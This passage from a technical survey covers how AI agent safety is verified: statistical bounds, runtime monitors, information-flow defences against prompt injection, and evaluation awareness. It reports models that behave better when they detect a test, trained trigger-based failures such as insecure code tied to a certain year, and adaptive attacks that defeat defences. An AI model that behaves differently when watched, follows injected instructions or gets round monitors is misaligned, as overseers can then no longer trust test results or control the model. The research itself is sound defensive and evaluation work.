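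The following formula gives the chance of guessing a secret after one observation, which is the Bayes vulnerability defined earlier:

E r₀. MAX r₁. E r₂ (with the same observation as r₀). match(r₁, r₂)

Run r₀ supplies an observation, r₁ a guess, and r₂ a secret that fits the observation. "Match" is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The result is again 0.625 for the learned policy's first action and even odds.

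For an average over values between a and b, Ahmadian and Torfah use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

N ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. The limits a and b must be known. Budde and colleagues illustrate why with a system in which one run in a thousand carries the entire reward. A standard 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only 39% of the time, because most samples included no such run.

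A maximum is harder to estimate, since the largest value in a sample may be well below the largest possible one. Extreme value theory extrapolates from the highest sampled values:

1. Choose a high threshold u, such as the value that 95% of the samples stay below.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the other samples exceed u. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ.
3. If ξ is negative, estimate the maximum as u − σ/ξ. Otherwise, the fitted distribution has no upper limit.
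4. Continue sampling until the estimated error is small enough.

With u = 0.9, σ = 0.02 and ξ = −0.4, for example, the estimated maximum is 0.95.

In a nested formula, the quantifiers share the permitted error, and their sample sizes multiply. The table shows some of the results at 95% confidence. The tasks, in order, are to find the best single guess at a password, the largest average difference in power use that different keys cause in a simulated chip, and the smallest group of possible senders in an anonymity network.

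| Task | Runs | Time | Tolerance | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ possible passwords | 17 million | 142 s | 0.02 | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| 10¹² possible passwords | 37 million | 322 s | 0.02 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Chip with 4-bit register | 0.6 million | 2 s | 4 mV | 7.22 mV | 7 mV |
| Chip with 16-bit register | 341 million | 23 min | 4 mV | 21.23 mV | 22 mV |
| Network, batches of 15 messages | 21 million | 55 s | 1.5 users | 3.97 | 4 |

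All the estimates are within the tolerance, but the password results depend on how the guesses are sampled. The 37 million runs correspond to only 600 guesses by Ahmadian and Torfah's formulas, with each guess compared with tens of thousands of passwords. Among a trillion possible passwords, 600 guesses will include the most common one only if the sampling favours common passwords.

The guarantee for a maximum is also weaker than the one for an average. The Pareto distribution fits the highest values only in the limit, as the threshold approaches the true maximum, and only if the values thin out regularly near the top. The error estimate relies on another approximation for large samples. Budde and colleagues reject textbook intervals for probabilities because those intervals are also reliable only in the limit. Suppose an agent's leakage varies smoothly between 0 and 0.1, except that one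 input in a billion makes it print the secret. This input can't be inferred from the sampled values, so the estimated maximum will be near 0.1 instead of 1.

Extreme value theory does not work for conditions that are only true or false, because their values have no tail to extrapolate. Ahmadian and Torfah instead stop at the first counterexample, or after ln δ / ln(1 − ε) samples without one. This is the same calculation as for the three million runs, and it shows only that counterexamples have probability below ε. In one test, on a circuit that sends data between chips, the exhaustive checker MCHyper found that a device address affects the output, which is intended but violates the formula. Their sampling tool, with a tolerance of 0.05, reported no violation, probably because two runs can reveal this flow only if all their other inputs agree, which is rare for random inputs.

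QHL also needs more runs than the sequential test when the question is only whether a difference exceeds a tolerance. For the chat server, it used about 203,000 runs. It does estimate the size of the difference, but with some error. In one setting, the tool estimated a difference of 0.011 with an error of up to 0.01 and reported that the limit of 0.01 was exceeded, although the true difference could have been as small as 0.001.

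### When use differs from testing

All these calculations assume that the test runs are independent and come from the same distribution, as *CORE-RL* (2026) states for the Clopper–Pearson method. An agent that keeps notes between runs violates this assumption because its later runs depend on earlier ones. The result applies after deployment only if real use follows the same distribution.

If one in ten test users has h = 1, the learned policy's overall harm probability in the tests is 0.9/34 + 0.1/18, or about 0.032, and enough runs will establish that it is below 0.05. If a clinic then deploys the agent only for patients with h = 1, the harm probability is 0.056. The bound holds only while fewer than 79% of users have h = 1. Testing each group separately would have revealed the problem, but only if the developers had known which groups to distinguish.

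Small differences between testing and use can invalidate a bound on rare harm. If one run in a thousand in use involves a situation that never came up in three million test runs, the tests provide no evidence about what happens in it, so the overall harm probability could be as high as 0.001, a thousand times the bound of one in a million. If developers can show that no kind of run is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the harm probability is at most ten times the tested bound. This is hard to show for a learned policy because, as Marzari and colleagues stress, its actions influence which states it encounters. A small change in the environment can therefore lead it into states that the tests never reached.

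Sampling also requires a probability for every choice that other people make. Budde and colleagues made such choices uniformly at random in their experiments. A test with random inputs measures the risk from random users, which may be far lower than the risk from an attacker. If one input in a billion triggers harm, three million random tests will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who knows the input can use it every time.

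## Language-model agents: runtime prediction and information-flow guarantees

The earlier methods need a manageable set of states and a transition model, and a language-model agent has neither. The agent's next action depends on the text of its conversation, which grows with every step, so a run never returns to an earlier state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. COOL-MC could check language models on the Frozen Lake task only because each prompt described just the rules and the current position. The transition model is missing because nobody can write down the probability that a customer or a web page will respond in a certain way.

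To get around this, some researchers describe the agent's situation with a few symbols and learn the transition probabilities from logs, which gives estimates for PCTL formulas. Others assume nothing about the language model and prove noninterference for the program around it.

### Predicting violations from a learned chain

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor that warns of unsafe behaviour before it happens. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

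1. An expert chooses yes-or-no predicates, here "stove on", "agent in the kitchen" and "away for at least the time limit". An abstract state is one combination of answers.
2. The developers log some runs, translate them into sequences of abstract states and count the transitions. In the example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, in the kitchen" lead to "stove on", so that transition gets probability 0.17.
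3. The model checker PRISM calculates P(G ¬unsafe), the probability of staying safe, from each abstract state.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

For rules with a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, the method adds a countdown to the state. The lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds for the household agent, and a check takes about 100 milliseconds in driving.

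Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the household monitor on an agent doing simulated chores. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. They learned each chain from 30 logged runs per task.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
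| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 halved both the unsafe runs and the completed tasks, so the stricter monitor was no better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. If completing tasks matters, adding a warning worked much better than stopping the run, but one run in seven was still unsafe.

The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written code and has no language model. The monitor warned of the violation before it happened in all seven test scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives. The warning came at least six seconds ahead in four scenarios, but less than one second ahead in the other three. The longest warning time, 38.7 seconds, required θ = 0.7, and at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

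### What the learned chain leaves out

The method has a statistical guarantee, but the experiments use too few runs for it to apply. To estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household chains. They used 30, and say they wanted to test whether the warnings are useful, not to certify the chains. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 runs give the probability of an event that happens at most once per run only to within about 0.25 at the same confidence level.

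How the method treats transitions that never appear in the logs also matters. For the household agent, it adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible, so that none gets probability 0. This works badly in driving, where a car stays in the same abstract state for thousands of steps. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 steps from a state, all of which return to it, and the car could also leave by arriving or by crashing. The added observations give each exit a probability of 1/1003, so the chain predicts an eventual crash with probability 1/2, whatever the true risk is. Without them, it predicts a crash with probability 0. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues leave them out for driving, which reduces the number of runs required to between 185 and 1,016 but assumes that transitions absent from the logs cannot happen.

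More data would not fix a poor choice of predicates. A Markov chain's predictions depend only on the current state, so that state must contain everything relevant about the past. In the kitchen example, a robot that has been away for one minute and one that has been away for nine are in the same abstract state, so the chain assigns them the same risk. Splitting the time into steps would solve this but add states. Finding predicates for everything in a language model's context is harder. An agent that left to fetch a glass of water and one that left to wait for a delivery may also share a state, although their prompts make absences of very different lengths likely.

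In the running example, predicates that leave out h would cause a similar error. The learned chain would give every user the average harm probability, which can be below 5% even when the probability for users with h = 1 is above it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such errors. The warnings also change the prompt, and therefore the policy, and the logs contain no runs with warnings.

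*AgentGuard* (2025) proposes learning an MDP of the agent's behaviour while the agent runs. The framework turns the agent's inputs and outputs into events, keeps updating the MDP from them, and applies probabilistic model checking to the current version. The MDP can track changes in the agent's behaviour, but the result still depends on which events the developers chose to distinguish.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases in May 2026 for research on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Of the 38 studies they included, 13 used temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model. The search missed some papers, including AgentGuard, which they found when they repeated it in September. They also warn against judging a monitor by the actions it blocks. In one study of agents that carry out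 transactions, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a mistake or a safety violation.

### Labels that follow the data

A chain learned from ordinary runs gives little information about how the agent behaves when an attacker writes some of its inputs. In a prompt injection, text that the agent was only supposed to read, such as an email, contains instructions that the model follows. In information-flow terms, if untrusted text is the high input and the agent's important actions are the low outputs, noninterference requires that changing the text does not change those actions.

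*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels, which mark each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. When a program combines two pieces of data, it gives the result the stricter label of each kind. For example, if an agent combines an account number from an emailed invoice (untrusted) with the user's bank balance (secret), the result is untrusted and secret. Each tool checks the labels of its inputs, so a payment tool can require a trusted recipient and an email tool can block secret data from being sent to outsiders.

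Labelling a language model's answers is difficult because any part of the prompt may influence any part of the answer. Each answer must therefore carry the labels of the whole conversation, and a single untrusted web page would prevent the agent from making any further payments. The dual-LLM pattern avoids this by using two models in separate conversations. A planning model calls tools but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data and can only return values.

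FIDES and CaMeL both build on this pattern. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which tracks labels as the agent runs and hides selected data from the planning model. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter treats the language model as a black box, labels inputs by source and checks the policy at each tool call (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). The loss of usefulness can be small. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data of tool-using agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

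However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point to two gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. First, if a program changes a public variable in only one branch of a decision that depends on a secret, the variable reveals which branch ran. A tracker that relabels variables only when the program changes them misses this leak whenever the other branch runs. The second gap is outside the interpreter. When a policy check stops a program, the refusal may depend on a secret, and an untracked loop that keeps retrying can leak more with each attempt. FIDES deliberately does not track flows through decisions, so that it remains usable.

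### A proof for the program around the model

Garby and colleagues close these gaps with the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, with commands to send a message to a model, receive a reply, work in a temporary copy of the conversation and clear the conversation. Every value and conversation has a label. If the model replies with code, that code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. The program stops if it is about to write to a public conversation because of a decision based on a secret.

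This calculus treats the language model as an arbitrary function from conversations to probability distributions over replies. The proof holds even for a model that always follows an attacker's injected instructions. It does assume that a reply depends only on the conversation sent, so a service that used data from other conversations would break the isolation.

The guarantee is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. For two inputs that differ only in high data, let μ(o) and ν(o) be the probabilities that the program finishes with the visible result o. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the program may run forever or a policy check may stop it. The definition requires numbers ω(o) that add up to at most 1, with

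μ(o) ≤ ω(o) and ν(o) ≤ ω(o) for every o.

The smallest possible ω(o) is the larger of μ(o) and ν(o), so the condition holds exactly when these maximums add up to at most 1. Here are three programs with the private bit h as the high input:

| Results if h = 0 | Results if h = 1 | Sum of maximums | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "check" 0.75, "act" 0.25 | "check" 0.5, "act" 0.5 | 1.25 | Fails |
| "check" 1 | Never finishes | 1 | Holds |
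| "check" 0.5, otherwise never finishes | "act" 0.5, otherwise never finishes | 1 | Holds |

The first row is the learned policy's first action, and the sum is its Bayes capacity from earlier. If a program always finishes, both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the condition holds only if the two sets are equal, which is ordinary probabilistic noninterference.

In the last row, an observer who sees "act" knows that h = 1. The definition still allows this because the results could become equal if the unfinished runs finished in the right way. Garby and colleagues limit such leaks by proving that half the sum of the differences |μ(o) − ν(o)| is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.5 in the last row. So if a program fails to finish in at most 1% of runs for either value of h, an observer who starts with even odds can guess h correctly with probability at most 0.505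 after one run, even if unfinished runs are visible. Repeated runs can reveal more, as with CaMeL's retry loop.

Garby and colleagues prove that every program in the calculus satisfies the condition by defining a second way of running programs. This version skips any computation whose label rises above what the observer may see and returns a dummy value instead. Skipping never makes a visible result less likely, because a skipped computation can't run forever. This version never uses the hidden data, so the probabilities of its visible results are the same for both inputs. They also add up to at most 1, so they can serve as ω.

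The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, and the interpreter that calls the language model is a Lean program covered by the theorems. The proof avoids state explosion because it follows the rules of the programming language instead of listing an agent's states. But it covers only information flow, so a model can still make harmful mistakes with trusted data, and it gives no bound on the probability of harm.

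Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so the calculus includes a command called "endorse" that relabels such data as trusted. For example, a quarantined model may sort an email into one of eight categories, and the agent may then use the category in its reply. If the program accepts only those eight values, an attacker can influence the reply by at most three bits. Endorsing data deliberately weakens the protection against untrusted instructions, but Garby and colleagues prove that it never weakens the protection of secrets.

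### Results on the banking benchmark

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called RANDORI in the calculus. RANDORI first practises on a simulated bank, where failed attempts do no damage, and then runs the finished program on the real one. They tested it on 16 banking user tasks from AgentDojo, with nine attacks on each. Three repetitions with each of three models gave 1,296 attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in two of them.

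Both successes came from the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the contents because the task required it. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate task fail.

In 97 of the 144 combinations, the program written for the user's task lacks the tool calls that the attack requires, so separating planning from reading is generally enough to stop it. The other 47 test the labels better. The table gives results for the two models on which Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL. The last column covers only finished runs of those 47 combinations.

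| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 139 of 141 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 141 of 141 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 134 of 134 |
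| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 141 of 141 |

RANDORI completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and almost twice as many as CaMeL with them. RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data, so the comparison is not quite like for like. With only 16 different tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 percentage points or more in each direction. Even CaMeL without policy checks resisted nearly every attack, so the benchmark hardly separates the agents on security, and the proof is much stronger evidence for the labels than these results are.

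More generally, Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested these defences on fixed lists of attacks. Twelve earlier defences, which tried to recognise or resist malicious text, also did well on such lists, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks tool calls against fixed rules. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-made adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The test used one weak model and one type of attack, and did not include stronger automated attacks.

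An adaptive attacker can get around a proven guarantee only by finding a case where its assumptions fail. The most vulnerable assumption is that the initial labels are correct. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who is tricked into pasting untrusted text into a request, so the system treats that text as trusted.

A label may also come from a detector that sometimes makes mistakes, such as one that looks for personal information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation in such cases, without assuming that the mistakes are independent. Suppose secret data leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.01%. But both may fail on the same unusual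 inputs, so the lowest safe bound is 1%.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

A noninterference policy may forbid what the user wants, even if it is perfectly enforced. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that answers anyone's meeting requests with the user's availability. An attacker who asks for a meeting learns something private, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it is working as intended. Declassification could permit the disclosure, but someone would have to write a release policy for every task.

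Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before the agent reads anything untrusted, and both run under the same monitor, which allows or denies tool calls. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. More precisely, suppose two runs of the real agent, with secrets σ₁ and σ₂ and the same attacker input, look different to the attacker. The reference agent must then also have two runs with these secrets that share an attacker input and look different to the attacker. These runs must start from the same memory as the real runs, but their attacker input may differ from that of the real runs.

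Suppose an email tells the assistant to send the user's calendar, and the assistant obeys. This satisfies relative security, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent send the same calendar. Now suppose the assistant also has access to a password-reset code, and the injected text makes it include the code in its reply. This violates relative security, because no email can make the reference agent reveal the code.

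This is a hyperproperty that requires two matching runs for any two given ones, so it alternates quantifiers as generalized noninterference does. Dongol proves it for whole classes of agents in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The main theorem concerns a monitor that withdraws tools the first time the agent reads untrusted text. If it withdraws every tool that an injection could call and never gives them back, the agent is relatively secure for every plan. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to obey. Afterwards, the monitor silently denies every injected call, so the attacker sees only what the plan does. The theorem has several conditions:

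- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call, not a longer program.
- The model may choose what to obey and when, but the timing must not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing or the denied calls.
- Runs are finite. For runs that may go on forever, the model must not keep obeying injections forever.

Withdrawing tools can stop the agent from completing its task. For example, an assistant that has to send a reply after reading an email can't do so if the monitor has withdrawn its email tool. This failure doesn't violate relative security, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't send the reply either. A monitor that denies everything would also satisfy relative security, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

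Relative security can also accept a serious leak. Suppose the agent is meant to check a sender's guess at a PIN, but an injection makes it print the correct PIN. A sender could tell any two PINs apart in the reference agent by guessing one of them, so relative security treats printing the PIN as no worse than the reference agent's behavior. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, requires the reference agent's input to depend only on the attacker's input, not on the secrets. It rejects the agent that prints the PIN, because one fixed guess can't distinguish between two PINs that both differ from it. The theorem about withdrawing tools also holds for the stricter version.

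Dongol also analysed 25 small example agents. A model of CaMeL's labels in their normal mode prevents leaks in which a quarantined model copies private data into an outgoing message, but it also blocks the honest reply. The labels miss a leak when the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer, the kind of flow that Garby and colleagues built their calculus to track. Dongol has not yet analysed CaMeL's stricter mode, which is intended to prevent such leaks. Asking the user to approve messages works only if the approval covers the exact text, because an injected call can use up a general permission to send one message. Even then, an attacker who can time the replies may learn whether a secret equals the approved text.

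Relative security covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to the two successful attacks on RANDORI, which diverted payments. It also gives no probabilities. Dongol treats the model's random choices as fixed in advance and the same in both runs, which is sound only if those choices don't depend on the secrets. Relative security also excludes agents whose model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, such as the household agent that ProbGuard monitored, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

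## Whether behaviour depends on being tested

The household chores that ProbGuard monitored and the banking tasks in AgentDojo were both tests. Their results apply to real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. It may not, even if the tasks are realistic, because the input can contain signs of a test, such as a benchmark's usual formatting, and the policy may respond to them.

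### The requirement as noninterference

Let t be 1 if the input carries signs of a test and 0 if it does not. For every task x and every history w of actions and replies so far, the requirement is

P(next action is a | x, w, t = 1) = P(next action is a | x, w, t = 0) for every action a.

This is probabilistic noninterference, with t as the high input and the agent's actions as the low outputs. As with untrusted emails, "high" only marks what must not influence the actions. It doesn't mean that t is secret, since the tester knows its value. If the environment also responds in the same way in both settings, each sequence of events has the same probability in both, and so the probability of harm is the same too.

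A PCTL bound can't replace this requirement, because whether it holds in a state depends only on the runs that start there. Suppose we add t to the state in the running example, and a policy always checks when t = 1 and acts at once when t = 0. Its harm probability is 0 in tests and 0.1 in use, so P(F harm) ≤ 0.05 is true in "ready" with t = 1 and false in "ready" with t = 0. The result for t = 1 puts no limit on the harm probability for t = 0, and more test runs would only give a more precise estimate for t = 1.

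### Why finite tests leave several policies open

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem about what a tester can infer. It has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. The candidate policies include some that respond to signs of a test.
3. Two of the candidates agree on every history that can arise in the test and differ on others.

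Then no test of this kind can determine which of the two policies the agent has. The probability of any test record is a product of the tester's probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, averaged over the signs that the agent may see. These factors are the same for both policies, so each record is equally likely under both, and any rule for judging the records is equally likely to give a particular verdict for either policy.

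The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption, which holds for any finite test of a rich enough class of policies, with or without signs of testing. Drawing more tasks like those in real use steadily shrinks the untested part, unless there are signs of testing, in which case every new test carries them too and the policy's behaviour without them stays untested. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely the second policy is, and a developer may have reasons from training to think it unlikely.

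A simulation in the same paper illustrates the difference with an agent that crosses a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails mark the safe path in every test layout but in only half of the deployment layouts. One policy always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes per setting, the two policies failed at similar rates in tests (0.009% and 0.008%), but in deployment the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48%. Five runs of the second policy in deployment layouts would have included at least one failure with probability 0.96.

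Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. With the exact wording from training, it gave the right label every time on new prompts. With paraphrased announcements, it gave a valid label in only a third of 2,880 cases, and all but one of these were the evaluation label. Ordinary training can therefore produce such a switch, but the switch can depend on particular words, and a tester who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

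### A bound from the information available

A second preprint by the same author, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), limits how far behaviour can diverge. Let R be the setting, test or deployment, each with probability 1/2. Let Z be everything the model receives and A its action, and let a loss between 0 and B measure how bad the action is. The mutual information I(Z; R) is the average amount by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about R. In natural units it is 0 if the input reveals nothing about the setting and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it reveals the setting completely. The bound follows in three steps:

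1. The setting can affect the action only through the input, so I(A; R) ≤ I(Z; R).
2. The total variation distance between the action probabilities in the two settings, which is half the sum of their differences, is at most √(2 · I(A; R)).
3. The expected losses differ by at most B times this distance.

The gap in expected loss is therefore at most B · √(2 · I(Z; R)).

If harm has loss 1 and everything else has loss 0, the gap is a difference between harm probabilities. The bound is informative only if I(Z; R) is below 0.5, because otherwise it is at least 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01, I(Z; R) must be at most 0.00005. The third step also requires the same action to count as equally harmful in both settings. Deleting a file in a sandbox may do no damage, so the tester has to score the action by the damage it would do in real use.

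The same steps work for an internal representation if the input affects the action only through that representation. This version can be tighter, because a network may discard the signs of a test before it computes an action. Training the network to discard these signs is therefore a possible remedy.

### Training against the signs

Santos-Grueiro tried this on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the setting from the model's last layer. At the same time, it trained the model to do its task and make the probe fail, with increasing weight on the second goal. The experiments used three deliberately trained failures, each tied to a cue in the prompt.

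| Failure and its cue | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim, if the user believes it | Stopped only near the highest weight | Stopped, then returned at higher weights |
| Writing insecure code, if the prompt gives a certain year | No effect | Stopped, then returned at higher weights |
| Revealing a memorised string, in debug mode | Stopped at a high weight | Stopped, returned, then stopped again |

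Probe accuracy did not reliably predict behaviour. In Qwen, it fell to chance at about half the weight needed to stop the model agreeing with false claims. Llama stopped leaking the memorised string even though probe accuracy never fell to chance. Chance accuracy shows only that this particular probe could not extract the information, so it does not establish an upper limit on I(Z; R) or a guarantee from the bound.

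The experiments are also small. They measured each failure with a fixed prompt, so the results show whether a behaviour switched on or off but little about how often it would occur. The cues stood in for signs of testing, and each was a single feature the researcher knew in advance.

### How often models notice tests

Current models often notice that they may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

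Anthropic put the figure for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, at about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

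These figures count what models write, which may miss what they represent internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured both in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They derived a direction in each model's internal activations from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, meaning that it correctly ranked a random prompt of each kind more than 70% of the time. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark questions showed no written sign of evaluation awareness. Across individual prompts, scores along the direction were only weakly correlated with written signs of awareness (below 0.19).

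An AUROC of 0.7 is enough to make the information bound weak. If the two settings are equally likely, it means that someone could guess the setting correctly at least 61% of the time. Even a bound calculated directly from the difference between the two sets of inputs would then allow the probability of harm to differ by at least 0.22 between settings. But real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, so part of the separation may be unrelated to testing.

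Heidari and colleagues found the distinction even in models that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuning on example answers made it clearer. Shifting the activations towards the "evaluation" side made models mention evaluation more often, but the experiment did not measure whether it also made them behave more safely.

### Noticing without acting differently

A model can detect a test in every run and still satisfy noninterference, as long as its action probabilities are the same whether or not it is being tested. The information bound is an upper limit, so a high I(Z; R) allows a difference in behaviour but does not guarantee one. To find out whether there is a difference, a tester has to change the sign that indicates a test and measure the model's actions.

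Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models' decisions in long safety tests with similar decisions in real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. But a correct description also hints at the desired behaviour, so this effect doesn't isolate sensitivity to testing.

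Claude Fable 5.2 did respond to a bare announcement. A tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rates for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. The 27-point difference is strong evidence against noninterference for Fable 5.2 on this task. It does not show how large the effect typically is, because the experiment used only one task and a line chosen for looking promising in earlier experiments.

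### Objections to the requirement

Some differences in context should change behaviour. An agent may reasonably delete records from a database if it learns that the database is a disposable copy. Santos-Grueiro concedes that suppressing such information can make a model worse at tasks that depend on it. Declassification addresses this by having the requirement compare only inputs that agree on a stated list of relevant facts. The list would include whether the database is a copy, but not whether someone is grading the run. The exception has to be narrow, because if only tests use copies, the permitted fact reveals whether the agent is being tested, and the requirement no longer rules out anything.

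Noninterference also says nothing about how safe the behaviour is. The original learned policy ignores t, so it passes, but for users with h = 1 it does harm with probability 0.056 in both settings. Conversely, a model that is safer in use than in tests fails the requirement without adding any danger. Developers therefore need a bound on harm as well, and for safety they can replace equality with a one-sided condition:

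P(F harm | t = 0) ≤ P(F harm | t = 1) + ε.

This is a relational reachability property, which a model checker can decide in polynomial time for a finite model.

The hardest objection is that testers can't produce perfectly matched pairs in practice. A test with a line removed is still a test, so the 34% for Fable 5.2 may also differ from its rate in real use. Replaying a recorded conversation comes closer, but once the agent departs from the recorded actions, the tester has to simulate the replies. Hsu and Arnesen instead used real decisions from production, but these only resemble the test decisions, so a gap between the two may come from differences in the tasks.

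### What an approximate version can establish

A tester can still make a narrower claim, such as "on tasks drawn from this set, adding or removing these signs changes the probability of harm within 50 steps by at most 0.05". If the signs have no effect, confirming the claim at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs with them and 3,000 without. The claim covers only the listed signs, and one clear difference larger than 0.05 refutes it.

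If a developer can run a task without any signs that it is a test, measuring harm on that task is simpler than comparing results with and without the signs. The comparison is useful because most existing tests contain such signs. If removing them from a random sample of these tests hardly changes the results, the developer has some reason to trust the other tests. A large change shows that the test results may be misleading, even if nobody knows why the model responds to the signs.

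Exact answers are possible for small models. For the frozen lake, a verifier could build a language model's induced chain twice, once with a line in the prompt announcing a test and once without it, and compare every probability. For a small neural network that receives t as a separate input, the requirement has the same form as global fairness with t as the protected attribute.

A tolerance of 0.05 or 0.01 is of little use for rare harm. If the probability of harm in tests is below one in a million, a permitted difference of 0.01 still allows a probability of about one in a hundred in real use. Confirming a tolerance of one in a million at 95% confidence would take about three million harmless runs without signs of a test, and those runs would already bound the harm without any comparison. A limit on the ratio of the two probabilities, as in differential privacy, would keep the bound small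 in real use, but it would have to be proved, because sampling can't confirm it without observing the rare harm many times. The LLMbda calculus can provide a proof if the only sign of a test is a separate piece of data, such as a configuration flag, but not if there are signs in the text of the task, because the agent has to read that text to do its work.
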